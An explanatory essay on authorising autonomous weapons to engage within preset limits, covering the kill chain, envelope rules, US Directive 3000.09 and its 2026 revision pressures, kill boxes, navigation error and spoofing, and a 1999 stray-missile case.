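# Letting weapons act within limits set in advance: how the limits work and whether they hold

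## What it means to authorise an engagement in advance

Some weapons can select and attack a target without a person approving that attack. People instead set limits before launch: where the weapon may attack, for how long, what kind of target, how many times, and what else must be true before it fires. Once the weapon is active, its software and hardware apply those limits. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. According to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia deployed such a weapon, the V2U, in February 2025. The V2U is a loitering munition, an expendable armed drone that circles an area until it finds a target and then dives on it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recounts that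 the V2U can reportedly find, choose and attack targets with no operator involved, even where radio control is impossible.

A mission's envelope is the full set of limits on it. Setting an envelope is a form of pre-delegation, which means giving authority in advance to use force if stated conditions are met. Whether envelopes hold is open to dispute, because enemies try to exploit them, sensors and software make mistakes, and commanders or governments may later want to widen them.

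### The steps of an engagement

An engagement is the use of force by a weapon against a target, from the decision to attack to impact. It follows finding and identifying the target and precedes assessing the damage. American airmen call the whole sequence "find, fix, track, target, engage, assess", or the kill chain. The phrase grew out of a 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force chief of staff, who predicted that it would be possible to find, fix or track, and target anything moving on the surface of the Earth. "Engage" and "assess" were added later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

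The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes what happens at each step. Sensors detect something that may be a target (find). Further observation confirms what it is and locates it precisely enough to attack (fix). The sensors then keep it in view (track), and if they lose it, someone may have to identify it again. Staff then choose a weapon and an intended effect, and obtain approval to attack (target). They also check the law of war, the list of places that forces may not strike, the likely harm to civilians, and the rules of engagement (ROE), which are orders that state when, where, against whom and how a unit may use force. Someone then confirms that the target is hostile and sends the order to the weapon's operator (engage). Afterwards, sensors collect evidence of the attack's effects (assess). People therefore exercise judgment mainly when they approve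 the attack in the "target" step and when they give the last confirmation in the "engage" step.

A person who sets an envelope hands the machine every step from finding a target to firing on it, which weakens some steps more than others. Machines have long helped with detection and tracking. The "target" step is harder to do in advance. Staff can check the law, the ROE and the no-strike list against a map and a general type of vehicle, but they can estimate the harm to bystanders only for the area as a whole, because nobody yet knows which vehicle will be attacked or where it will stop. The final confirmation is reduced to comparing a sensor reading with a stored description. Assessment may not happen until someone can look at the area again.

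Letting AI handle only the early steps of targeting delegates much less than authorising an engagement in advance. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine, still unpublished, under which AI could start some steps of the process while a person supervises. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a defence official insisted the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets on their own. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, made the same distinction to Task & Purpose, between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. A weapon authorised in advance controls the chain from detection to impact, but only within its preset limits.

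Air forces already authorise people in much the same way. Under its doctrine, the U.S. Air Force may pass the authority to engage down to an aircrew, with criteria the crew must meet before releasing a weapon. But a pilot with such an order still looks at the target and can hold back for a reason nobody wrote down, while a drone can hold back only for reasons in its program.

### Approving, supervising and authorising in advance

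The kinds of human control differ most plainly in what happens if the operator does nothing. If a person must approve each attack, the weapon does not attack. Writers on the subject call this a human "in the loop", and it roughly matches the US category of semi-autonomous weapons, which should engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. If a person supervises with a veto, the attack goes ahead unless they stop it. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a common definition of these "on-the-loop" weapons as robots that select targets and deliver force under an operator who can override them. With authority given in advance, nobody expects the operator to do anything after launch.

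People need enough time and information to use a veto well. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a set of proposals to the US Congress, calls for a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and exemptions for time-critical defence. Five seconds may be enough to stop a weapon that has plainly gone wrong, but it is hardly enough to study an unclear image. Requiring a person's approval can also give them little real control. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini argue that time pressure and opaque software can reduce people to a marginal role in a decision that is formally still theirs.

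A single machine can also work under more than one arrangement. Anduril, a US arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", and the drone can carry out the whole mission by itself. But Just Security notes that, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator makes the final decision on each target. If the radio link fails in flight, the operator loses the veto, and a supervised weapon then acts on advance authority unless its designers made it hold fire when the link drops.

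The term pre-delegation comes from nuclear command. On 18 April 1956 President Eisenhower signed an authorisation that let US air-defence forces use nuclear anti-aircraft weapons in certain emergencies without further approval. An expert panel had warned that a bomber attack would leave too little time to ask, according to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010). Broader guidelines followed in May 1957, and in late 1959 Eisenhower approved instructions for the heads of the Atlantic, European and Strategic Air Commands, according to the Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). The Joint Chiefs of Staff's declassified *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* contains most elements of a modern envelope. Commanders could act only when urgency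 clearly ruled out a presidential decision. The stated reason for the delegation was that an attack might disrupt communications. The authority lapsed as soon as anyone could reach the President or a successor, and commanders had to make sure that nobody assumed it "through accident or misinformation". A chapter of *Understanding Cyber Conflict* has since applied the term to cyber weapons. Eisenhower, however, delegated to a few generals he trusted, and any of them could have declined to fire.

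### The envelope as a rule

The generals' instructions left room for interpretation. A draft of February 1957 limited any nuclear use to such numbers of weapons and such military targets "as are necessary", according to Wellerstein (2020), in *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*. A general can work out what "necessary" means on the day. A program needs a number, a boundary or a test, so an envelope for a machine takes the form of a rule:

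FIRE ⇒ (p ∈ A) and (t₀ ≤ t ≤ t₁) and (c ∈ C) and (n < N) and F

Here p is the target's position and A is the permitted area. t is the present time, and t₀ and t₁ are the start and end of the permitted period. c is the kind of target and C is the permitted class or classes. n is the number of attacks already made and N is the maximum. F stands for all the remaining firing conditions together. The arrow means "only if", so the weapon may fire only when all five terms are true, and it does not have to fire even then.

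In a hypothetical mission, a drone is authorised to search a 10 km by 10 km area for 30 minutes and attack at most two armoured vehicles. Here A is the 100 square kilometres of ground, t₁ is half an hour after t₀, C is armoured vehicles, and N is 2. For F, a commander might add that the drone must hold fire if its camera shows people on foot near the vehicle. This would be an autonomous mission under the US definitions because "armoured vehicles" is a general class, not one chosen formation.

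A drone that carries only two missiles cannot exceed the cap of two, but one that carries four needs software to enforce it. Launches are simpler to count than destroyed vehicles, because a drone can reliably register its own launches but may not be able to tell a burning tank from a smoking one. If the cap counts launches, a miss uses up half the allowance. Drones that share one cap also need a link to share the count, and an enemy may be jamming that link.

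The terms do not all give the same protection. If a delivery van drives through the box ten minutes into the mission, it is inside the area, the period has not run out, and the drone has attacks left. Those three of the five terms allow an attack on the van, as they do on everything else on the road. Only the target class and the firing conditions can rule one out.

### How an envelope can fail

The machine may misjudge whether a condition holds. The rule refers to the real position and the real vehicle, but the drone can test only its estimates of them, from satellite navigation, a clock and image-classification software. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 civilian vehicles pass under the camera and the classifier mistakes one in a thousand for armour. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is about 18 per cent. An enemy can deliberately make errors more likely,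 and the Department of Defense lists jamming, spoofing (feeding a system false signals) and decoys among the causes of failure, along with coding mistakes and human error. People can misjudge conditions too. According to the National Security Archive, in January 1963 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, worried that a commander with advance nuclear authority might take an accidental explosion for an all-out attack.

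An attack can meet every condition and still be wrong. The sensors may correctly identify an armoured vehicle in the box, but its crew is trying to surrender, or it is an armoured ambulance, or friendly troops captured it an hour ago. A better classifier for armour would not help, because the fault is that the rule does not exclude these cases. Eisenhower's instructions had a similar gap. According to *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001), they mostly did not distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on US forces overseas, so a sudden conventional advance into West Germany could have met the conditions for a nuclear reply, although Eisenhower had reservations about replying in that way.

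Someone could also change the conditions. A commander under pressure might double the box, add trucks to the target class or raise the cap to ten, and the drone would then keep perfectly to an envelope that the original authoriser would have refused. An intruder who got into the mission files could do the same. The drone's technical accuracy doesn't prevent this, so it matters who may edit the envelope and who finds out about the edits. Delegating authority to people carries a similar risk. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that in 1958 Eisenhower was concerned that the authority might pass further down, for instance to the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe, without specific presidential approval.

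### The case for advance authority and the basic objection

Militaries give three main reasons for wanting to authorise engagements in advance. The enemy may jam the link between weapon and operator, making a weapon that needs approval for each attack useless just when the fighting is hardest. Attacks may come too fast to wait for a person's approval, which was the argument for Eisenhower's air-defence authorisation and is now the argument for letting a ship's guns fire automatically at incoming missiles. And there may be more weapons than operators: Anduril sells teams of drones commanded by a single person. In the hypothetical mission, the armoured vehicles are slow enough for a person to approve each attack if the link holds and an operator is free, so the case for authorising that drone in advance depends on the risk of jamming and the shortage of operators.

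Some writers go further and argue that judgment exercised beforehand can be better. The American Mind's *Machines Under Command*, an opinion piece, argues that without a clear framework, operators and engineers will improvise the hardest decisions in the moment, even though commanders could have governed those decisions in advance. Deveraux (2026) wants US policy to define human judgment across the whole engagement process rather than fixate on what an operator can do after activation. This view has some merit, because a staff with a day to plan can consult lawyers and maps, while a tired operator with five seconds to veto an engagement cannot.

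The basic objection is that someone who decides in advance cannot know what will happen later. McGeorge Bundy, a White House aide, warned President Kennedy in January 1961 about the danger of "decisions-in-advance", though Kennedy let Eisenhower's instructions stand. Just Security describes a modern case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now hunt single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, or how far the commander who approved the original target would be accountable for an unlawful attack on one of them.

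More planning does not remove this objection, because the missing facts do not yet exist when the planners meet. A smaller envelope weakens it, because less can change in a small place over a short time. At 60 km/h a car crosses the hypothetical box in ten minutes, so the traffic present at launch could be replaced about three times during a half-hour mission. Cutting the mission to five minutes would prevent most of that turnover, but a smaller envelope also makes the weapon less useful. A drone that flies at 100 km/h and sees a strip one kilometre wide can scan about 50 square kilometres in half an hour, but only about eight in five minutes.

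## The US rule: Directive 3000.09 and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main US rule for weapons that act within limits set in advance is Directive 3000.09. The Department of Defense first issued it on 21 November 2012 and replaced it with the current version on 25 January 2023. It binds the department's staff, but it is a policy, not a statute, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress.

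The 2023 revision changed little of substance. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, called it "not a major policy change", according to the defence news site Breaking Defense (2023). The Department of Defense cited advances in technology in announcing it, but Horowitz attributed the timing to a bureaucratic requirement to reissue, update or cancel directives every ten years. The revision made the approval process easier to start. Breaking Defense reported that it had not always been clear whom to approach. The 2023 text names an office to receive requests and sets up a working group to advise on them.

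The directive covers the design, purchase, testing and use of armed systems with autonomous functions, whether their force is lethal or not. It leaves out mines, cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles and munitions that an operator steers by hand. It also leaves out systems that are not weapons, which may include software that picks targets and passes them to a separate launcher. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the department should treat such software as a weapon system in its own right.

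### Finish in time and in place, or stop

Paragraph 1.2.a.(1)(b) comes closest to requiring limits set in advance. Under it, a weapon should complete its engagements within a time frame, an area and other constraints that match its commander's and operator's intentions. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. Of these constraints, the 2012 version included only the time frame.

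The paragraph contains no numbers. A box of 100 square kilometres for half an hour or one square kilometre for two minutes would satisfy it, if the commander intended it. The directive therefore ties the weapon to the commander's limits but does not restrict how wide those limits may be.

Suppose the drone in the hypothetical mission starts attacking an armoured vehicle near the edge of the box, and the vehicle drives out before impact. The drone must then break off or get input from its operator. If the enemy is jamming the radio link, the drone can only break off, so its designers have to make it able to abort an attack on its own.

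Testing, training and doctrine also need only give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will meet this requirement. No finite set of tests can show that a weapon will never leave its area. If a drone stays inside its area in all of 300 independent trials, the testers can be 95 per cent confident only that it will leave the area in fewer than about one mission in a hundred. Even that assumes that combat resembles the trials. The directive calls for tests against enemies who adapt and use realistic countermeasures, but testers can try only the countermeasures they have thought of.

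### A chosen group or a general class

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends largely on how its operator has specified the target. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it attacks only a specific target group chosen by the operator, meaning a discrete set of potential targets such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or flight of aircraft. This holds even if its software determines when to fire and steers it to impact. A weapon that may attack any tank of a given model it comes across is autonomous, because the operator has specified only a target class.

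The distinction matters because an operator who chooses a formation knows something about those particular tanks, such as where they are and perhaps what is near them, while an operator who chooses a class knows only what such tanks look like. The weapon then selects which tanks to attack, which also determines who else is nearby during the attack.

Some weapons are hard to classify as autonomous or semi-autonomous. A lock-on-after-launch missile flies towards an area, switches on its seeker and homes in on what it finds there. The directive counts it as semi-autonomous if its users follow procedures that maximise the probability that the seeker will detect only the chosen targets. But tanks moving at 40 km/h travel two kilometres during a three-minute flight. If the seeker searches a circle with a one-kilometre radius, the chosen tanks may have left it and other vehicles may have driven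 in.

The same missile can therefore be semi-autonomous when a crew fires it at a formation that scouts are watching, and work much like an autonomous weapon when a crew fires it at a road where tanks might be. The definition depends on what a weapon "is intended to" engage, so examining the missile could not settle how to classify it. The swarm that Just Security describes, whose target formation scatters before the drones arrive, raises the same problem. The directive does not state how long a scattered formation remains a specific group. This matters because purely semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior approval that autonomous ones do.

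### Taking a drone through the senior review

Suppose the US Army wants to build the drone from the hypothetical mission, which hunts armoured vehicles as a class. Its staff would first check the four exemptions in paragraph 1.2.d of the Department of Defense text:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed vehicles, ships, aircraft or staffed bases against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only materiel targets (equipment, as opposed to people);
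- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, again by selecting only materiel targets;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, as a jammer might.

A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision fits the exemption for defending crewed ships. The Army's drone fits none of the exemptions because it searches for vehicles to destroy. Adding an operator with a veto would not exempt it, since the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defence. An exempt weapon still has to pass testing and a legal review, and staff have to record why it is exempt before formal development and again before fielding.

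The drone therefore needs two approvals. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all give the first before formal development begins. Formal development starts at a decision point called Milestone B in a major programme, or after the preliminary design review in a smaller one. The officials check that the design lets people exercise appropriate judgment, that it should keep engagements within the intended time and area, and that its method of selecting targets accounts for risks to anything that is not a target. For the drone, this means asking how it will tell an armoured vehicle from a delivery van, and what it will do when it can't. The officials also want plans for realistic tests that include enemy action, and a preliminary legal review.

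The same officials decide on fielding, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research. The drone must already have been tested under realistic conditions, and its makers must have shown that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Operators need training in what the drone can and cannot do. The Army must also have a system for noticing changes in the drone's surroundings, data or use that could make it fail, and lawyers must have finished their review.

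Fielding includes putting a prototype into operational use, so the Army could not avoid the second approval by sending a few experimental drones to the front. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding.

These are demanding questions, and two rounds of review give the officials a chance to stop a bad design before the department has spent most of the money. But the approving officials and the working group that supports them all belong to the department that wants the weapon, so the directive gives no outsider a vote.

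### New reviews and waivers

An approval covers only the weapon and uses the officials considered. A modified version needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what they approved. Adding supply trucks to the drone's target class or adapting a drone approved for open desert to fight in a city would probably require new approvals. Retraining its image classifier on a few hundred new pictures is a harder case because the directive does not define "substantially". The service that owns the drone has to submit it for review, and the working group, if asked, advises on whether a review is necessary.

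The triggers concern changes to the weapon and its approved uses. A commander who doubles the search box for one afternoon needs no new review if the bigger box still falls within the kind of operation the officials approved. The directive requires the service to watch for changes such as an enemy fielding better decoys, and to test the drone again where necessary, but it does not clearly require the senior officials to reconsider their approval if the drone itself stays the same.

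In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review. Any of the three under secretaries or the vice chairman may request the waiver. It covers the approvals and the checks that go with them, but not the separate requirements for testing, appropriate human judgment and compliance with the law of war. The directive does not define urgency or set an expiry date for waivers. A war that creates an urgent need for new weapons is also likely to bring the unfamiliar surroundings and enemy tricks that the review is meant to examine.

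*The NDAA*, a guide to recent defence legislation (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), explains that section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 defence act now requires the department to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of a waiver. The notice must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex, and must give the reason for the waiver, the weapon or technology concerned and the expected duration. Earlier acts require a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive, and yearly reports until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons that the department approves and deploys. None of these requirements gives the committees a veto, and the department could use a weapon under a waiver for weeks before notifying them.

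### How much failure is acceptable

The directive aims to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that lead to unintended engagements, meaning force used against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack. According to the glossary, minimising failure means reducing the risk to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. It "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

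This clarification is sensible, since any weapon carries some risk of hitting the wrong thing, but it makes safety a trade-off. The classifier in the earlier illustration had about an 18 per cent chance of at least one false match among 200 civilian vehicles. If engineers made it stricter, so that it erred once in ten thousand vehicles instead of once in a thousand, that chance would fall to about 2 per cent, but the classifier might also miss half the real armour. Someone has to decide which setting is acceptable. The directive gives no figure, though it requires the under secretary for research to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

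The definition of an unintended engagement is also flexible, because it includes collateral damage only when the damage goes beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. If a drone destroys the right vehicle and kills a bystander, that may count as a success under the directive, depending on what the commander had accepted in advance.

### What "appropriate" leaves open

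The directive's best-known requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. The text does not define "appropriate". It leaves open whether someone must exercise that judgment at launch or at the moment of firing, how much that person must know about the target, and how many weapons one person may oversee.

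The directive does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does, and the phrase appears nowhere in it. The senior review exists to decide whether the department may build and field weapons that attack without a person's approval. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, whom Basumallik and colleagues quote, reads the standard as calling for broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. On this reading, a person could assess the area, decide to launch and then leave the weapon to operate by itself.

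Some passages come close to requiring an off switch. Operators must have clear procedures for activating and deactivating a weapon's functions, and the department's ethical principles for AI call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. These provisions would let people stop a weapon, but they do not require anyone's approval before it attacks.

The 2012 definition covered a weapon that attacks without further intervention by a "human operator", as FAS recorded when it came out. The 2023 revision changed this to "operator", which does not loosen the rule further because the current glossary defines an operator as a person. Supervision by another machine would not count as intervention by an operator.

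In an August 2018 working paper for the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, the United States defended the flexibility of "appropriate," arguing that no single level of human judgment suits every case. It said that the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon, and that computers perform some functions better than people do. The paper also distinguished judgment from control. An operator who reflexively approves every strike a machine recommends controls the weapon but exercises hardly any judgment.

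Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, considers the 2023 directive an inadequate response to their dangers. It wants "meaningful human control" over the use of force. In a 2016 memorandum written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, it preferred "control" to "judgment" because it saw control as a stronger requirement that includes judgment. On this view, a commander who thought carefully before launch has exercised judgment, but nobody controls the attack on a vehicle that turned up 20 minutes later.

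Defenders of the US position can reply that "meaningful" is no more precise than "appropriate", and that requiring approval for every shot would produce the reflexive button-pressing that the working paper describes. The first reply is fair but limited. The second is a valid objection to such a rule, but it does not answer the point about the vehicle that turned up later.

The two standards could lead to opposite verdicts on the Army's drone. American reviewers could approve it if commanders had good information about the area and kept the box small, but Human Rights Watch would probably object that nobody could intervene in a particular attack. The directive does not settle the question, so for any weapon that goes to senior review, "appropriate" means in practice what the approving officials accept.

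### The pressure to rewrite the directive in 2026

Those officials now work under orders to move faster. Basumallik and colleagues report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo in January 2026 that included the phrase "speed wins", and that he argued in it that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave Hegseth until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09. The memorandum also requires a yearly review of the directive, which the department first reissued after more than ten years.

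The memorandum orders agencies to speed up their use of AI and to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires that AI systems be reliable, robust and controllable, and that agencies test them rigorously. It does not contain the phrase "human judgment", so the department could keep the old standard, define it or drop it and still claim to have complied.

A week later Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hurried rewrite. He asked how a new directive would prevent friendly fire, and what safeguards would apply if the update shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He also warned that enemies might trick hastily fielded weapons into killing allied troops or local civilians, so that the host country would restrict or close its bases and airspace to US forces.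 Even if such errors were rare, an enemy could gain a good deal from a single one. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published any.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defence authorisation bill, finished in June, would write the existing review process into law and set criteria for testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). If this became law, the department could no longer abolish the review by rewriting its own policy. The committee also tried to specify what "appropriate" means. Weapons would have to allow human operators to supervise them, include a means of intervening or stopping, have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and keep records of how they selected targets. A central repository would collect reports of failures, unintended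 behaviour and near misses.

Two parts of the bill are firmer than the directive. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the bill would essentially ban the use of AI or autonomous technology to launch nuclear weapons, as well as lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The nuclear ban is clear. The ban on lethal force still depends on the word "appropriate", though the requirements for supervision and intervention make it more specific than the current rule. A drone could perhaps meet those requirements with an operator's screen and a stop button that work only while the radio link lasts. Requiring that a weapon allow supervision is weaker than requiring that someone supervise it, and nobody could supervise it while the link was jammed.

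Enforcement may be a problem too. The bill would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that these weapons work against adaptive enemies, but the Arms Control Association notes that the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The committee also endorsed autonomous weapons in general and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

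Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House of Representatives' draft includes a plan for guidelines on AI that supports or recommends decisions about the use of force. These guidelines would cover some of the targeting software that may fall outside Directive 3000.09.

Disputes over other matters have delayed the legislation. Democrats blocked the Senate version in mid-July because of the war in Iran, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026). The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, under a rule that attached it to a contested bill on voter identification. On 22 October the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, was still urging Congress to include limits on military AI, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.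 Congress does not appear to have passed a final bill by early December.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published the updated directive either, three months after the President's deadline. If it has changed the directive without publishing the new text, the law still entitles the congressional defence committees to a briefing within 30 days. If it has not changed the directive, the January 2023 version remains in force.

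## Limits on where a weapon may act

Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to finish its engagements inside the area its commander intends, but it gives no method for drawing that area or keeping the weapon inside it. US forces drew such areas for pilots and gunners long before they programmed them into drones.

### Kill boxes

A kill box is an area of ground, with the air above it, in which forces may attack without coordinating each attack with other forces nearby. Joint doctrine from 2014 classes it as a "permissive" measure, meaning that it opens an area to attack rather than closing it, according to FlyAndWire's *Kill Boxes Part I* (2025), an article on a site for flight-simulation players. In a blue kill box, the article says, aircraft may attack ground targets without further coordination. A purple kill box also allows artillery and other fire from the ground, so its airspace has a floor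 as well as a ceiling to keep aircraft and shells apart.

Planners can put a box into effect at a set time or hold it "on-order" until an event such as the enemy's arrival triggers it. FlyAndWire's *Kill Boxes Part III* (2025) adds that a box in effect is either open or closed. According to a Department of Defense history, the first joint manual on kill boxes came out in 2005 and recorded lessons from the invasion of Iraq. Another Department of Defense account notes that a later proposal dropped the colours and adopted the Global Area Reference System. The system is a worldwide grid whose smallest cells measure five minutes of arc on a side, or about nine kilometres from north to south. The 10 km box in the hypothetical mission is close in size to one of these cells.

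Kill boxes exist mainly to save radio calls and to stop friendly forces from hitting each other. Pilots still have to identify what they attack inside one and follow the rules of engagement, because not everything there is a target. A drone has no pilot to do this. If a commander closes the box mid-mission because friendly troops are moving in, an aircrew hears the order by radio, but a drone with a jammed link keeps treating the box as open.

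### The weapon's position and the target's position

In the firing rule set out earlier, the area limit applies to the target. Engineers often limit the drone's own position instead, with a software boundary called a geofence, because a drone can measure its own position more directly than the target's. But suppose the drone is 200 metres inside the eastern edge of the box and its camera picks up a vehicle 800 metres further east. A geofence alone would allow the attack, even though the vehicle is 600 metres outside the box.

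To apply the limit to the target, the software calculates the target's position by adding the measured direction and distance to the drone's own position. A one-degree error in direction misplaces a vehicle two kilometres away by about 35 metres. The error in the drone's own position can grow much larger than that, so both limits depend mostly on navigation.

The boundary itself is simple to program. The mission file holds the coordinates of the corners. For a rectangle, the software makes four comparisons. For an irregular shape, it can draw a line outwards from the point in question and count how many edges the line crosses, since an odd number means that the point is inside. (A fast drone also has to start turning before it reaches the edge, which is a matter for the monitors discussed in a later section.)

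This arithmetic will rarely fail, but its two inputs, the boundary and the drone's estimate of its own position, are much less reliable. A planner may mistype a corner of the boundary, or an intruder may move it. The Department of Defense requires protection against tampering and hacking appropriate to the harm that interference could cause, and it tells the armed services to make AI in weapons resilient against spoofing.

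### How a drone estimates its position

Navigation satellites, such as those of the American GPS, broadcast the time and their own positions. A receiver uses the time each signal took to arrive to calculate its distance from that satellite. It needs at least four satellites because it has to solve for three coordinates and the error in its own clock. The signals are very faint at ground level, so a low-power transmitter nearby can drown them out.

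An inertial system needs no outside signal, so radio jamming doesn't affect it. Its sensors measure acceleration and rotation, and software adds these up to estimate speed and then position. Small errors accumulate. If the estimated speed is wrong by 1.5 km/h, the estimated position will be off by 1.5 km after an hour. Good aircraft systems drift by roughly that much, while the cheap sensors in small drones can drift far more. Most navigation software therefore uses satellite fixes to correct the inertial estimate.

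Jamming stops the receiver from getting position fixes. The receiver usually detects the loss, so designers can decide in advance how the drone should respond. Spoofing is more dangerous to an area limit because the receiver keeps reporting a position, but a false one. Ilie (2026), in *Cum au ajuns rachetele rusești să confunde Kievul cu Lima*, reports that Ukraine has used electronic warfare to make Russian missiles confuse Kyiv with Lima.

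Software could easily reject a jump of that size, because no missile can travel that far in a second. A slow shift is harder to catch. One defence is to keep a separate inertial estimate of position that satellite fixes never correct, and to raise an alarm when it differs from the satellite position by more than drift can explain. A spoofer can then move the drone undetected only about as far as it might have drifted anyway, so a margin wide enough for drift also gives some protection against spoofing.

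Drones can also navigate by matching camera images of the ground to stored images of the terrain. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that Russia has equipped its Geran attack drones to do this, which makes them less dependent on satellite signals. A match corrects drift in the drone's estimated position, as a satellite fix would, but it requires ground with recognisable features, which smoke, snow or darkness may hide.

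### What a safety margin costs

Suppose the enemy jams satellite navigation just as the hypothetical drone enters its box, and the drone's position error then grows by 1.5 km an hour in each direction. That figure is one standard deviation, so about two-thirds of errors would be smaller. To stay inside the real box, the drone has to keep a margin from the estimated edge. The margin in the table is two standard deviations.

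| Minutes since losing the signal | Position error (km) | Margin on each side (km) | Usable area (sq km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 81 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 64 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 49 |

By the end of the mission, the usable square measures seven kilometres on a side, which leaves 49 of the original 100 square kilometres. If errors follow a normal distribution, a drone whose estimated position is on the inner line still has a 2.3 per cent chance of being beyond the nearest edge of the original area. A margin of three standard deviations would cut that to about 0.1 per cent but leave only 30 square kilometres.

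Small boxes lose the largest share of their area. After half an hour, a box four kilometres wide would shrink to one square kilometre, and one three kilometres wide would disappear. The earlier advice to keep envelopes small therefore helps only if the mission is also short or the navigation is good.

Dropping the margin more than doubles the usable area at the end of the mission, which is tempting, especially if scouts have seen armour near the edge. Commanders also remember that cautious boundaries have let enemy forces escape. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, planners drew the fire support coordination line too far forward. Short of this line, aircraft had to coordinate their attacks with the ground commander. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Joint Fire Drill* recounts that Republican Guard forces fleeing Kuwait escaped as a result, because Army artillery could not reach them and the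 Air Force was not allowed to attack them.

If a commander drops the margin, the attack will still usually fall inside the box, and the map in the mission order will look the same. Suppose that the drone attacks in the last minute, and that the vehicle's estimated position is equally likely to be anywhere in the area the software allows. The chance that the vehicle is actually outside the box is then about 0.4 per cent with the margin and about 12 per cent without it.

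The lost area often matters less than its size suggests. The drone described earlier can scan only about 50 square kilometres in half an hour, so it could not search the whole box alone even without a margin. The software could also widen the margin as the error grows, instead of applying the full 1.5 km from the start. The usable area would then average 73 square kilometres over the mission. A fixed margin is easier to check and explain, but commanders would have less reason to switch off a growing one.

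### The missile that landed near Sofia

On the evening of 28 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an air-defence missile site locked its radar on to a NATO jet near the Bulgarian border. The pilot fired a HARM, an American missile that homes in on radar emissions. NATO's spokesman, Jamie Shea, said the missile strayed after the radar switched off, according to CBS News' *Stray Missile Hits Sofia*. It destroyed a house in a suburb of the Bulgarian capital, three miles from the centre, but hurt nobody.

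The missile landed 30 miles from the border according to the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Plane Mistakenly Hits Bulgarian Suburb*, or 40 miles according to CBS News. Analysts told the newspaper that Yugoslav forces might have provoked the shot and then switched off the radar on purpose. That was speculation, but the tactic would have taken little effort and sent a NATO missile into a country that largely supported NATO.

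In June the British government told Parliament that six missiles had fallen on Bulgaria since the conflict began (Hansard, 1999). NATO had admitted that five came from its aircraft in error, and the sixth was probably Yugoslav. None injured anyone. Bulgarian leaders offered to mark their western border with lights to help allied pilots navigate.

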